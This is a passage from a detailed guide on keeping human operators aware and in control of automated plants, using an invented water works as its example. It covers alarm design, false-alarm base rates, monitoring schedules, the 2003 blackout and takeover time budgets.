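Professionals can lose awareness too. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) tested 16 certified controllers in simulations with paper flight strips, with electronic strips that flagged conflicts, and with a fuller tool that also let them try out plans. Awareness was lower with the electronic strips than with either the paper strips or the fuller tool. In heavy traffic, it dropped with the fuller tool as well. Yet where expert observers saw any difference in performance,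 they rated the controllers better with more automation. Awareness and performance did not change together, and neither rose or fell steadily with the level of automation.

Several things could explain the disagreement:

- Licensed operators know their plant well enough to notice when something is off, even if they have been less involved. Students have nothing to fall back on.
- The nuclear experiment automated written procedures. A machine that works through a checklist may free the operator to watch the plant, whereas a machine that decides for the operator may not.
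- Professionals are hard to recruit, so the samples are small. Onnasch and colleagues' method scores any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie, and a small study can therefore produce a zero even if the effect is real.
- One ranking from "less" to "more" automation may be too crude. Jamieson and Skraaning favour this explanation, and they report that several airlines gave up rigid definitions of levels after trying to use them.

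Research on cars is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies with conflicting results on whether partial automation changes the driver's workload.

A water company can't wait for the dispute to end. Its worst case is an AI adviser that has been right for weeks giving a professional operator bad advice late in a quiet shift, and neither side offers evidence on that case. The sensible course is to assume that operators can lose awareness and to test for this on site, rather than rely on the level of automation to predict how much they will lose, and most of the protections are inexpensive.

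### Showing what the machine is doing

A natural first remedy is to let the operator see more of the machine's work. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on this idea, which researchers call transparency. A transparent system displays what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. (Some engineers use the same word for nearly the opposite, a system so unobtrusive that the user forgets it is there.)

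The results were mostly encouraging. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect. In several experiments, people who had to judge a machine's proposals accepted more of the correct ones and rejected more of the wrong ones when they could see the machine's reasoning. Judging proposals in this way is close to the water works operator's job.

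Only two experiments found that giving people more information increased their mental workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, they seem to have found the extra text a burden to read. The remaining experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

Evidence for displaying the machine's next action is mixed. Drone operators had better awareness when they could see the aircraft's past, present or projected path. But supervisors' awareness did not improve when a robot that already reported its observations and actions also reported the predicted outcome.

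Skraaning and Jamieson ran the three experiments most relevant to a control room, using licensed nuclear operators. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators found the work less complex when the displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned. Announcing what had failed and why improved awareness, but announcing only which equipment had failed did not. In the last experiment, a single automated agent ran a plant start-up, and operators could follow it on dedicated displays. The displays brought no clear benefit, and the operators detected fewer process deviations and made fewer checks, perhaps because they were watching the agent instead of the reactor.

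At the water works, this is a reason to put the information on the screen the operator already uses. The screen could show a 12-hour trend of the chlorine dose with the pump's 80% limit drawn across it. A line of text beside the filters could give the next action, its time and its reason, such as "Wash filter 3 at 14:20 because resistance is rising faster than usual." These figures are invented. The trend helps with perception, the reason with comprehension and the planned action with projection.

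The research has limits. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, more than half were about military work, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people.

### Giving the operator something to do

A better display still leaves the operator reading. One way to make them think is a prediction check, in which they write down what they expect a value to be before they look at it. The steps are simple:

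1. Choose a value that the AI adviser has not mentioned recently.
2. Without looking, write down the expected value and a reason for it.
3. Look at the reading.
4. If the difference is larger than an agreed margin, find out why before doing anything else.

Making a prediction first could help an operator notice the jammed chlorine sensor in the invented example. The sensor's trend line stays flat at a healthy value, which looks reassuring to someone glancing at the screen. But an operator who has just predicted that the chlorine would drop, because the river has been getting dirtier all morning, will find the flat line surprising.

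The evidence for prediction checks is indirect. It comes from the generation effect and the finding that active control protects awareness, not from trials in control rooms. The checks could also become a habit that operators complete without thinking. Operators will look at the answer before predicting if managers punish them for wrong predictions, so managers should respond to a wrong prediction by checking the plant, never by reprimanding the operator.

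Periods of manual control have somewhat better support, from Endsley and Kiris and from Louw and colleagues, and also keep manual skills in use. The operator should take over a task they can easily reverse, such as switching pumps while the storage tank is about half full, and leave the automatic limits active. Practicing with chlorine would put the town's water at risk.

Shortening the watch is the most direct way to counter the vigilance decrement, but a plant with only one operator can't rotate staff. It can instead break up the watch with different kinds of work and bring in a second person for breaks. Reducing the number of systems each operator monitors should also help. Controllers in Willems and Heiney's simulations had lower awareness when traffic was heavier, and participants in the 1993 complacency experiments caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task. Adding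 a second treatment plant to the same console because "the automation runs it anyway" is therefore likely to make the operator less aware.

### Automation that responds to the operator's attention

A system could measure the operator's vigilance and hand back some work when vigilance drops, rather than on a timetable. This is a form of adaptive automation. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested it with 14 professional controllers from Italy.

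The controllers wore electrodes on their scalps and supervised simulated traffic based on Munich airport for 45 minutes at a time. In one run, automation stayed at its highest level throughout. In the other, software estimated vigilance from brain signals and adjusted the level of automation every five minutes. When vigilance was low, controllers had to do more by hand, and the display highlighted aircraft they hadn't looked at and showed them questions about the traffic.

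The vigilance score fell by 49.9% between the first and last five minutes with fixed automation, compared with 21.4% with adaptive automation. The share of time that the software classified as low vigilance went from 60% to 39%. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner.

These differences are large, but the score should be interpreted with caution. To calibrate it, Di Flumeri and colleagues assumed that each controller was vigilant in the first five minutes of a 15-minute run and not in the last five. They then used the same score both to trigger the changes and to judge whether the changes had worked. They could not measure whether anyone controlled traffic better, because the automation left the controllers too little to do. The gaze results provide some support, since they are independent of the score and show differences in the same direction.

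They also had no run in which the level changed at random times. They expected random changes to work less well, but without that comparison, any regular periods of manual work might have helped as much. This matters to a plant manager because a timetable costs almost nothing and doesn't require operators to wear electrodes for 12 hours.

Handing work to someone who isn't paying attention is also risky. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, asked 31 people to steer a simulated car at 70 km/h while occasionally changing a CD. An eye tracker detected when they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. In one condition, people steered and the automation took over when they looked away. In another, the automation steered and switched off when they looked away, forcing them to steer. The car's maximum distance from the lane centre was greater when the system forced distracted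 people to steer. The automatic backup kept the car closer to the centre than ordinary manual driving did, and participants preferred it to being forced to steer.

The two experiments seem to conflict because their participants were inattentive for different reasons. The controllers were bored and had spare capacity, while the drivers had their eyes and one hand on a CD player. More work may make a bored operator more alert, but it will overload a busy one, and a simple measure of attention may not distinguish between the two. At the water works, an operator who is outside taking a sample is busy, as the drivers were, so the automation should keep running everything it can until the operator returns.

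### Measuring awareness

A manager who introduces any of these measures should test whether the operators know more as a result, not just ask them. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which a knowledge test showed an improvement that participants' own ratings did not, and suggest that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask the operator about all three levels of awareness: what a value is, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records.

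Willems and Heiney used SAGAT, eye tracking, expert observers, questionnaires and a new tool that used questions taken from the operational system and recorded how quickly and correctly controllers answered. Using several methods made sense because each one leaves something out.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze probes, such as SAGAT | What the operator can report with the screens blank | Whether they know where to find a value they haven't memorised; it also needs a simulator |
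| Live queries during work | How quickly and correctly the operator answers with the screens on | What they would have noticed without the question, which also adds work and may direct their attention |
| Eye tracking | Where the operator looks, how soon and for how long | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Self-ratings | How aware the operator feels | Changes the operator doesn't know they missed |

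Eye tracking is the easiest measure to misread. In the experiment with brain signals, controllers made slightly more separate glances per second with the fixed, high automation, even though their vigilance fell furthest in that condition. Someone counting only glances would have judged that condition the better one. Di Flumeri and colleagues interpreted the glances as wandering, which is plausible but hard to prove from the eye data alone.

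For a small plant, freeze probes during simulator training and live queries on the job would probably be enough. A colleague could phone once a shift and ask which filter will need washing next. If the operator has to search through screens for a minute to answer, the delay is worth noting even if the answer is correct, because it suggests the operator wasn't keeping track of the filters.

### A monitoring schedule for one shift

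The schedule below is for a day shift at the invented water works, from 06:00 to 18:00. Its times and durations are also invented, and a real works would have to test and adjust them.

| Time | Task | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:00–06:15 | Handover: go through the last 12 hours of trends and the automation's next planned actions | Start with a current picture |
| 07:10 | Prediction check: river cloudiness in an hour's time | Projection |
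| 08:00 | Predict the chlorine level, then test a hand sample and compare it with the sensor | Perception; catches a jammed sensor |
| 08:50 | Prediction check: load on the chlorine dosing pump, with a reason | Comprehension |
| 09:30–09:50 | Switch pumps by hand, with automatic limits active | Active control |
| 10:30–11:00 | Break; the process engineer takes the console | Shorter watch |
| 11:25 | Prediction check: which filter will clog next, and when | Projection |
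| 12:00 | Predict and test chlorine | As at 08:00 |
| 13:20 | Prediction check: a value the adviser has not mentioned today | Perception |
| 14:00–14:30 | Break; the process engineer takes the console | Shorter watch |
| 14:45 | Prediction check: tank level at 16:00 | Projection |
| 15:00–15:20 | Switch pumps by hand, with automatic limits active | Active control |
| 16:00 | Predict and test chlorine | As at 08:00 |
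| 16:50 | Prediction check: how the evening peak will affect the filters | Projection |
| 17:45–18:00 | Handover to the next operator | Pass on the picture |

The times of the six prediction checks should shift by up to half an hour from day to day, and the checks should cover different values. Otherwise, operators will learn to look at the right number just before each check. The hand samples stay at fixed times because the duty table requires one every four hours.

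All this work has to fit into one operator's 720-minute shift. If reviewing a recommendation takes 4 minutes, the 40 recommendations take 160. The prediction checks take 5 minutes each, or 30 in all, and three hand samples at 15 minutes each take 45. Manual control adds 40 minutes, the breaks 60 and the two handovers 30. The total is 365 minutes, which leaves 355, or just under half the shift, for general monitoring and for anything that goes wrong. If the adviser made 100 recommendations a shift, reviewing them would take 400 minutes, and the operator would have less than two hours left.

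Monitoring is weakest on the night shift, when no process engineer is in the building. The better choice is for the company to pay a second person to cover the operator's two breaks. Otherwise, it could let the operator rest near the console and accept that nobody is really watching for an hour. The schedule should say which arrangement applies, not just "break".

On a bad day the operator will have to drop some of these tasks. Manual pump switching goes first, because an operator dealing with a flooded river has enough to do by hand. The prediction checks can go next, but the operator always takes the chlorine samples.

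## Detecting abnormal situations and alerting the operator

Even a good monitoring schedule leaves gaps, and the operator relies on alarms to cover them. Whether an alarm sounds depends on what the system can detect about its own state, so abnormal situations fall into three kinds.

The system detects when it has reached a known operating limit. At the invented water works, this happens when the river's cloudiness passes 50 units or the AI adviser's confidence drops below a set value, and the alarm can show exactly what happened. The power-grid assistant that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe works this way.

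In an unexplained anomaly, the system detects abnormal data but can't identify the cause. For example, the chlorine reading jumps, and the software can't determine whether the water changed, the sensor is failing, or something corrupted the data on the way to the control room. The system can still raise an alarm, but the operator has to diagnose the cause.

In a silent error, the system is wrong but has no indication of it. For example, a chlorine sensor reads too high, the controller cuts the dose to match, and the adviser recommends no change. Unlike known limits and unexplained anomalies, a silent error produces no signal for the operator to respond to, so unless an independent check exposes it, detection depends on the operator's own monitoring.

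### Cross-checks that expose silent errors

Some errors trigger no alarm only because nobody programmed a check for them. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, treats six identical readings in a row as a sign of a stuck sensor. This rule and the detectors used with it caught 99.6% of stuck values in simulated data, but only 62.5% when Klymenko inserted the faults into recordings from real equipment. Some real sensors round so coarsely that they repeat values even when working properly, so the rule had to be turned off for them.

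A slowly drifting sensor is harder to catch, and Klymenko proved why. A reading is the true value plus the sensor's bias plus random noise. If a tank's level reading creeps upward, either the tank is filling or the level is steady and the bias is growing. Both produce the same readings, so no software can tell them apart from that sensor alone, unless the reading climbs faster than the tank could physically fill.

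A second sensor that measures the rate of change lets the software distinguish a drifting level sensor from a filling tank. Adding up the rates gives an expected level. If the tank is filling, the expected level and the reading rise together. If the level sensor is drifting, the gap between them grows in proportion to time, while the random error in the sum grows only with the square root of time, so the gap eventually stands out. In the simulations, the software correctly identified the sensor as the cause of 2 of 207 detected drifts with one sensor and 198 of 213 with two. The simulated rate sensor was immune to the faults, but a real one won't always be.

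The hypothetical water works could use flow meters on the inlet and outlet to calculate how fast its tank fills or drains. For chlorine, software could compare the amount the pump delivers with the sensor reading. The hand sample taken every four hours adds a check that is almost independent of the sensor. A second sensor of the same model in the same pipe is a weaker check because the same dirt can foul both.

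An AI adviser can also omit a hazard that it is able to report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 radiology descriptions, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding. The models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a separate AI critic with an open-ended instruction caught every omitted finding. The models are no longer the newest, and one flagship model in the wider study was mostly unaffected. Still, a water company whose adviser only recommends a coagulant dose has a reason to run a second model that checks for other problems.

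### Thresholds and the base rate

Every added check also brings false alarms. A typical detector calculates how far the readings depart from normal and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults, and catches them sooner, but harmless variation then sets off more alarms.

Klymenko compared three detectors on recordings from a water-circulation rig with 33 deliberately induced faults. The fastest found all 33 with a median delay of 5 seconds, but raised about 180 false alarms an hour. The slowest also found all 33, with a median delay of 35 seconds and 11 false alarms an hour. Klymenko's own method found 32, with a median delay of 15 seconds and 46 false alarms an hour. Some of these "false" alarms came from real changes in the rig that nobody had labelled, but an operator would still have had to check them.

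Giving each sensor its own alarm limit makes false alarms more likely as sensors are added. If each of *s* independent sensors has a probability *p* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*. With 20 sensors at 5% each, that is 64%. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025), on water networks, recommends a single statistic that accounts for how the sensors normally move together. Designers can then set one false-alarm rate for the whole system. Requiring a larger deviation before each sensor triggers an alarm also reduces false alarms, but makes the system less sensitive.

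Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal checks, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a fault. In 100,000 checks:

- 100 involve a fault. The detector catches 95 and misses 5.
- 99,900 are normal. The detector raises a false alarm on 1,998.

That makes 2,093 alarms, of which 95, or about 4.5%, are real. Catching every fault would raise that share only to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

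Published test results can hide this problem. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports a neural network that caught 13,387 of 13,495 anomalies in data from a water-treatment testbed, with false alarms on 2.07% of normal sequences. About 98% of its alarms were real, but 45% of the test set was anomalous. With the same error rates in a plant with one fault per 1,000 checks, about 4.6% of the alarms would be real.

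The term "false positive rate" also has two meanings. In *Ti-iLSTM* it would be the share of normal checks that set off an alarm. *AquaFusionNet* (2025) uses it for the share of alerts that laboratory tests did not confirm, and reports 2.3% from a six-month test of a contamination detector at seven water sites. An operator needs the second measure, because it describes the alarm in front of them. The detector also missed 1.1% of the events the laboratory confirmed, but the laboratory tested only periodically, so neither percentage covers contamination that came and went between tests.

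### Why operators discount alarms, and what a second stage changes

Suppose the hypothetical waterworks ran the detector with the 95% and 2% rates once a minute. An operator would get about 15 alarms in a 12-hour shift, but only about two real ones every three shifts. After a few weeks, an operator who assumed that any given alarm was false would be right more than 95% of the time. That assumption would come from experience with the detector rather than laziness, but the few real alarms would look the same as the false ones.

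A two-stage alert keeps the sensitive detector but sounds the alarm only if a second check confirms the problem. When the detector flags something, a silent note appears on the screen and software runs the second check on independent evidence. If that check has the same error rates as the detector, it confirms about 90 of the 95 real alerts and 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so about 69% of the alarms that sound are real.

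The drawback is that no alarm sounds for 10 faults in 100, up from 5, although an operator who looks can still find the silent note. The gain also depends on the two checks being independent, because a second check on the same faulty sensor would confirm the same false alerts. Some faults don't leave time for confirmation. For contamination at the water works, the automation should still close the intake at the first stage, and the second check should inform the decision to reopen it.

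### What deserves an alarm

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's guide *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. "Pump 2 started" is therefore not an alarm and belongs in a log. One way to test a proposed alarm is to write down what the operator should do, how soon, and what happens otherwise. If nobody can say what the operator should do, the alarm shouldn't exist.

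The guide's numbers come from ISA-18.2 (the American standard for alarms in process plants), IEC 62682 (its international counterpart), and the third edition of EEMUA 191 (a guide from an association of equipment users). EEMUA has since published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes, steady plant | About 1 | More than 2 |
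| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms left standing for a long period, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA-18.2) or under 10 (EEMUA 191) | More than 20 |
| Split of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Many high-priority alarms |

The target of one alarm per 10 minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. The magazine Chemical Engineering puts the most an operator can manage over the long term at 12 alarms an hour, twice the target. It also says the targets come largely from the experience of companies on the committees. They are benchmarks for large central control rooms, not measured limits of human ability, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants to adjust them.

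One alarm every 10 minutes adds up to 72 in a 12-hour shift. At the invented water works, five detectors like the one above would produce about 75 alarms, not counting ordinary alarms or the adviser's 40 recommendations.

An alarm's priority should reflect the consequences of the problem and the time left to act. The cooling plant of a physics experiment, described in *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025), follows ISA-18.2 and divides alarms into two classes. Critical alarms notify the person on call at any hour and reach the laboratory's dispatchers, who have a ranked list of experts to phone. Other alarms wait for business hours.

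The same installation cuts nuisance alarms in several ways. A dead band keeps an alarm from switching on and off when a reading hovers around the limit. An alarm that starts at 50 units might clear only below 47. A delay keeps brief spikes from triggering an alarm. Shelving lets the operator hide an alarm for a limited time. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) adds state-based alarming, which changes the limits and priorities with the state of the equipment. For example, the low-flow alarm on a filter at the water works should stay off while the filter is being washed. Each of these methods can also hide a real fault, so the shift handover should include a list of shelved or suppressed alarms.

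### Alarm floods

By the same standards, an alarm flood starts when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5 per 10 minutes. It usually comes when the operator most needs help. Suppose a short power cut at the invented water works stops the main pump. Within two minutes the console shows 25 alarms for low flow, low pressure, idle dosing pumps and a falling tank, which would take more than four hours to handle at 10 minutes each.

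All 25 alarms have the same cause, but only one identifies it, and newer alarms soon push that one down the list. If alarms for causes and effects have the same priority, a common fault according to the IChemE Safety Centre, the list doesn't show the operator where to start. The centre warns that operators may then stop using the alarms and look for the cause some other way. exida, a safety consultancy, reports that the US Chemical Safety Board named poor alarm design, including the lack of state-based alarming, as a contributing factor in a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

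*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of operator support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, were divided into four groups. The first had no special support, the second had alarm prioritisation, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI system that detected the fault early and listed recovery steps. Each participant faced two simpler faults and one with an alarm flood.

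Prioritising alarms made no difference to errors in the simpler faults but reduced them in the alarm flood. AI support led to faster recovery and better performance in the simpler faults, but in the flood its only clear effect was that participants acknowledged more alarms. With about 22 people per group, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The reduction in errors from prioritisation is also uncertain, because it was one of 31 comparisons between the same two groups, and one or two of those could look significant by chance. The results still favour fixing the alarm list before buying an AI system to interpret it.

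### What AI detection and grouping add

Machine learning can find combinations of readings that no single limit would catch, but the evidence from real plants is discouraging. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) tested 29 methods on 25 years of hourly data from the Blayais nuclear site in France, where leaves in the river can clog the cooling-water filters and force a reactor to shut down. Most methods found the obvious clusters of clogging but rarely caught isolated events. Many also flagged two scheduled shutdowns, because the methods detect anything unusual, whether or not it is harmful.

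Averaging the scores of all 29 detectors gave one of the better results. One shared false alarm, in March 2007, coincided with a high river and a strong tide, which are ideal conditions for clogging. Staff may have prevented a shutdown by acting early, so the danger may have been real. The plant's owner, EDF, had not put any of the methods into operation.

A detector's performance in simulation is a poor guide to its performance on site. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found that detection rates from a simulator did not carry over to a real plant at the same permitted false-alarm rate. In Klymenko's work, false alarms rose from 0.22 an hour on simulated data to 3.6 an hour on recorded signals. Detectors can also miss events or raise alarms late. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes one that missed a tank overflow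 in testbed data and raised some other alarms only after the events had ended.

Software that groups alarms by likely cause has produced more impressive results, though in office computing rather than process plants. In *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026), the LOGOS system reduced the median number of alerts per incident from 1,658 to 12. A language model using its output fully or partly diagnosed 20 of 25 incidents, and for those 20 it reached its best diagnosis a median of 16 hours before the outage.

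*Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026), which presents a generator of test data for telecom networks, acknowledges that grouping alarms can't help with a fault that raises none. It also reports that one of the alarm fields had accidentally included a label for the root cause, so a program that just read the label would have solved 28 of 40 test incidents. Buyers should therefore ask for results on their own plant's past incidents.

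Language models can also turn a detector's output into a readable explanation, but a convincing explanation gives the operator no independent evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested four small models that run on a plant's own computer. Conventional detectors identified the right cause in 90% of 260 incidents. Given the same evidence without the detectors' diagnoses, the models identified the right cause in 47% to 59%. When asked to explain the detectors' diagnoses, the models explained the 26 wrong ones as fluently as the rest.

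### The blackout of August 2003

Everything so far assumes that the alarm system itself is running. On 14 August 2003, the one at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, was not. U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon:

- **14:14.** The alarm software stalls while processing an event. No further alarms reach the control room, and nobody there realises it.
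- **14:32.** A neighbouring company, AEP, calls about a high-voltage line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator has no alarm for it and dismisses the report.
- **14:41.** The main server fails. The system moves its programs to a backup, including the stalled alarm software, and the backup fails 13 minutes later.
- **15:05 to 15:41.** Three major lines touch overgrown trees and disconnect.
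- **15:08.** Computer staff restart the main server. Diagnostics show every process running, but the alarms are still frozen, and the staff don't check with the operators.
- **15:42.** A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working.

For almost an hour and a half, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was healthy. Most of the system was still collecting valid data, so they could have checked the lines by hand had they known to. Charts on the control-room wall went flat when the servers failed, much as a jammed chlorine sensor's trend would, but there is no sign that anyone noticed. Neighbouring companies, a nuclear plant and the regional coordinator all called with information that didn't match the screens. The operators discounted these calls because of what their outdated screens showed, when they should have started to doubt the screens.

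The failure spread across eight US states and into Canada and left 50 million people without power, according to Shepard's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (2003). The stalled software was only part of the cause. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the North American grid reliability body, rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blames the decisions of people and organisations, including the failure to trim trees. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that the investigators also concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. But operators who don't know that lines are failing have little reason to take such a drastic step.

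### An alarm for the alarm system

The task force noted that an alarm system can be designed to report its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's was not. The design rule is that the failure of a monitor must itself raise an alarm. North American grid operators have a formal requirement, reproduced in WECC's *TOP-010-1*, that an "alarm process monitor" must notify the system operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives a "heartbeat" as an example. In a typical version, the alarm software sends a regular signal, and the monitor alerts the operators if the signal stops. NERC allows the monitor to be part of the same system as the alarm processor, but the two must not fail together.

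A warning that the alarm system has failed has to reach the person relying on the alarms. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, they sent automatic messages to the computer staff instead. A heartbeat signal that only shows the software is running would have missed the problem after 15:08, when the alarm process was running but producing nothing. A better test sends an artificial fault through the whole chain and confirms that an alarm appears on the operator's console.

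At the invented water works, the system could send a test fault every 10 minutes. If two in a row failed to arrive, a small device with its own battery would sound a buzzer, and the operator would switch to reading the main instruments by hand. (These figures are invented too.) The buzzer can also fail, so the operators should check it once a week by blocking the test signal. No device covers the phone calls, so when someone outside reports a problem the screens don't show, the operator should check an instrument that doesn't depend on the control computer before deciding the caller is wrong.

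## Handing control to the operator

When an alarm starts a takeover, the operator has to work out what is wrong, choose a response and make the equipment carry it out, often after hours in which the automation needed no help. Most research on takeovers concerns drivers, who have seconds to respond. An operator at a water works usually has minutes but goes through the same steps.

### The takeover step by step

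Suppose a filter fails at the invented water works and lets dirty water through. The operator takes over in seven steps, and the machine has a task in each.

1. Notice: the operator hears the alarm and attends to it. The machine has to reach the operator anywhere on the site and make the signal stronger until someone responds. An alarm that only lights up a screen is useless while the operator is at the river taking a sample.
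2. Orient: the operator works out what state the plant is in. The machine has to show what it detected, what it has been doing about it and what it has stopped doing. If it has been silently correcting for a fault, the operator starts with a false picture.
3. Decide: the operator chooses a response. The machine should show the options and the minutes left for each. Without a deadline on the screen, a careful operator can keep checking until it is too late.
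4. Act: the operator closes a valve or changes a dose. The controls must respond at once, and the automation must keep running everything the operator hasn't taken over. This goes wrong if the machine treats the rescue as an error and reverses it, as Wen concluded from the 737 MAX accidents.
5. Confirm who has control: the machine shows, for each pump and valve, whether it or the operator is in charge. Otherwise both may move the same valve, or each may leave it to the other. Two pilots settle this aloud, with phrases like "I have control".
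6. Stabilise: the operator keeps control until the readings settle. The machine's safety limits stay on, and it must not resume by itself. The danger here is relaxing when the alarm stops, while dirty water is still in the pipe.
7. Hand back: the operator returns control deliberately, after the machine has checked that the plant is inside its operating limits and shown what it will do first. If the automation restarts with its old settings, it can undo the repair within a minute.

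Operators don't always complete these steps in order. If the water stays dirty after the valve closes, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and the operator has to return to the second step with less time left.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of a problem and the point after which action is too late. A takeover fits into it if

detection + noticing + diagnosis + decision + action + process response < time available

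Detection is the time from the first sign of a problem to the alarm. Process response is the time the plant takes to react after the operator acts. Both are easy to leave out because the operator isn't doing anything during them.

At the water works, dirty water from the failed filter would reach the town's supply tank in 20 minutes. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The meter takes 3 minutes to confirm that the cloudiness isn't a passing air bubble. The operator takes 1 minute to get to the console, 6 to find out which filter has failed and whether the meter is right, 4 to decide between shutting one filter and diverting all the filtered water, and 2 to enter the commands. The valves and the flow then take 5 minutes to respond. The total is

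3 + 1 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 21 minutes

so dirty water reaches the tank, although nobody was slow.

The works has three ways to fix this. It could set the trigger earlier, so that detection takes 1 minute instead of 3, though this would cause more false alarms. It could have the AI adviser prepare a diagnosis, showing the suspected filter beside the readings that point to it. Checking that might take the operator 2 minutes instead of 6. Or it could install an automatic diversion, which sends the filtered water to waste if the operator hasn't dealt with the problem. Because the plant takes 5 minutes to respond, the diversion must start by minute 15, which is 12 minutes after the alarm.

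| Remedy (invented figures) | Minutes needed, of 20 | Minutes needed if the adviser's diagnosis is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | Does not apply |
| Earlier trigger | 19 | Does not apply |
| Prepared diagnosis | 17 | 23 |
| Earlier trigger and prepared diagnosis | 15 | 21 |
| Automatic diversion at minute 15 | 20 | 20 |

The last column assumes that an operator who gets a wrong diagnosis spends 2 minutes rejecting it and then needs the full 6 minutes to find the real cause. Even with the first two remedies in place, 8 minutes is too long. Only the diversion is effective however long the operator takes, so the works should install it first and use the other remedies to make it rarely necessary. An unneeded diversion wastes some water, but that is a small loss compared with a tank of dirty water.

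Starting the automatic diversion at minute 15 leaves no margin, so a real works would start it sooner. The diversion relies on the same meter as the alarm, so both fail if that meter jams. It can also conflict with the operator, who without the other remedies is entering commands from minute 14 to minute 16. The screen should therefore show a countdown to the diversion, and the duty table should specify whose command takes priority.

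A single figure for each stage also leaves out variation. If a diagnosis takes 6 minutes on average, many will take longer, and a time budget with one minute to spare will often be too short. Planning for a slow operator in bad conditions is safer. Adding up the slowest time for every stage would overestimate the total, since few people are slow at every stage in the same takeover, so the best figure comes from timing whole takeovers in drills.

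### How quickly drivers take over

Far more data exist for cars than for control rooms. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies' 520 average times, one for each group and condition, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

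The meta-analysis also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Longer time budget rather than shorter | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 seconds |
| A visual task with the hands free, rather than no task | +0.29 seconds |
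| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 second |
| Request by sound or vibration, rather than by a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of signal come from five or fewer studies each.

Drivers with more time take longer because they have less reason to hurry. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 when there was little urgency. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. So 2.72 seconds describes how fast people reacted in these experiments, not how much time they needed, and a designer who treats it as a requirement will allow far too little time.

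The real figure is probably higher for other reasons too. Participants got a second faster after a single takeover, while the owner of a reliable car may not have had one for months. Only five of the studies used a real car. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that its meta-analysis used averages, so some individuals could have been much slower, and that collisions come from those individuals. Conditions with a higher average also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the problem is worst where takeovers are already slow.

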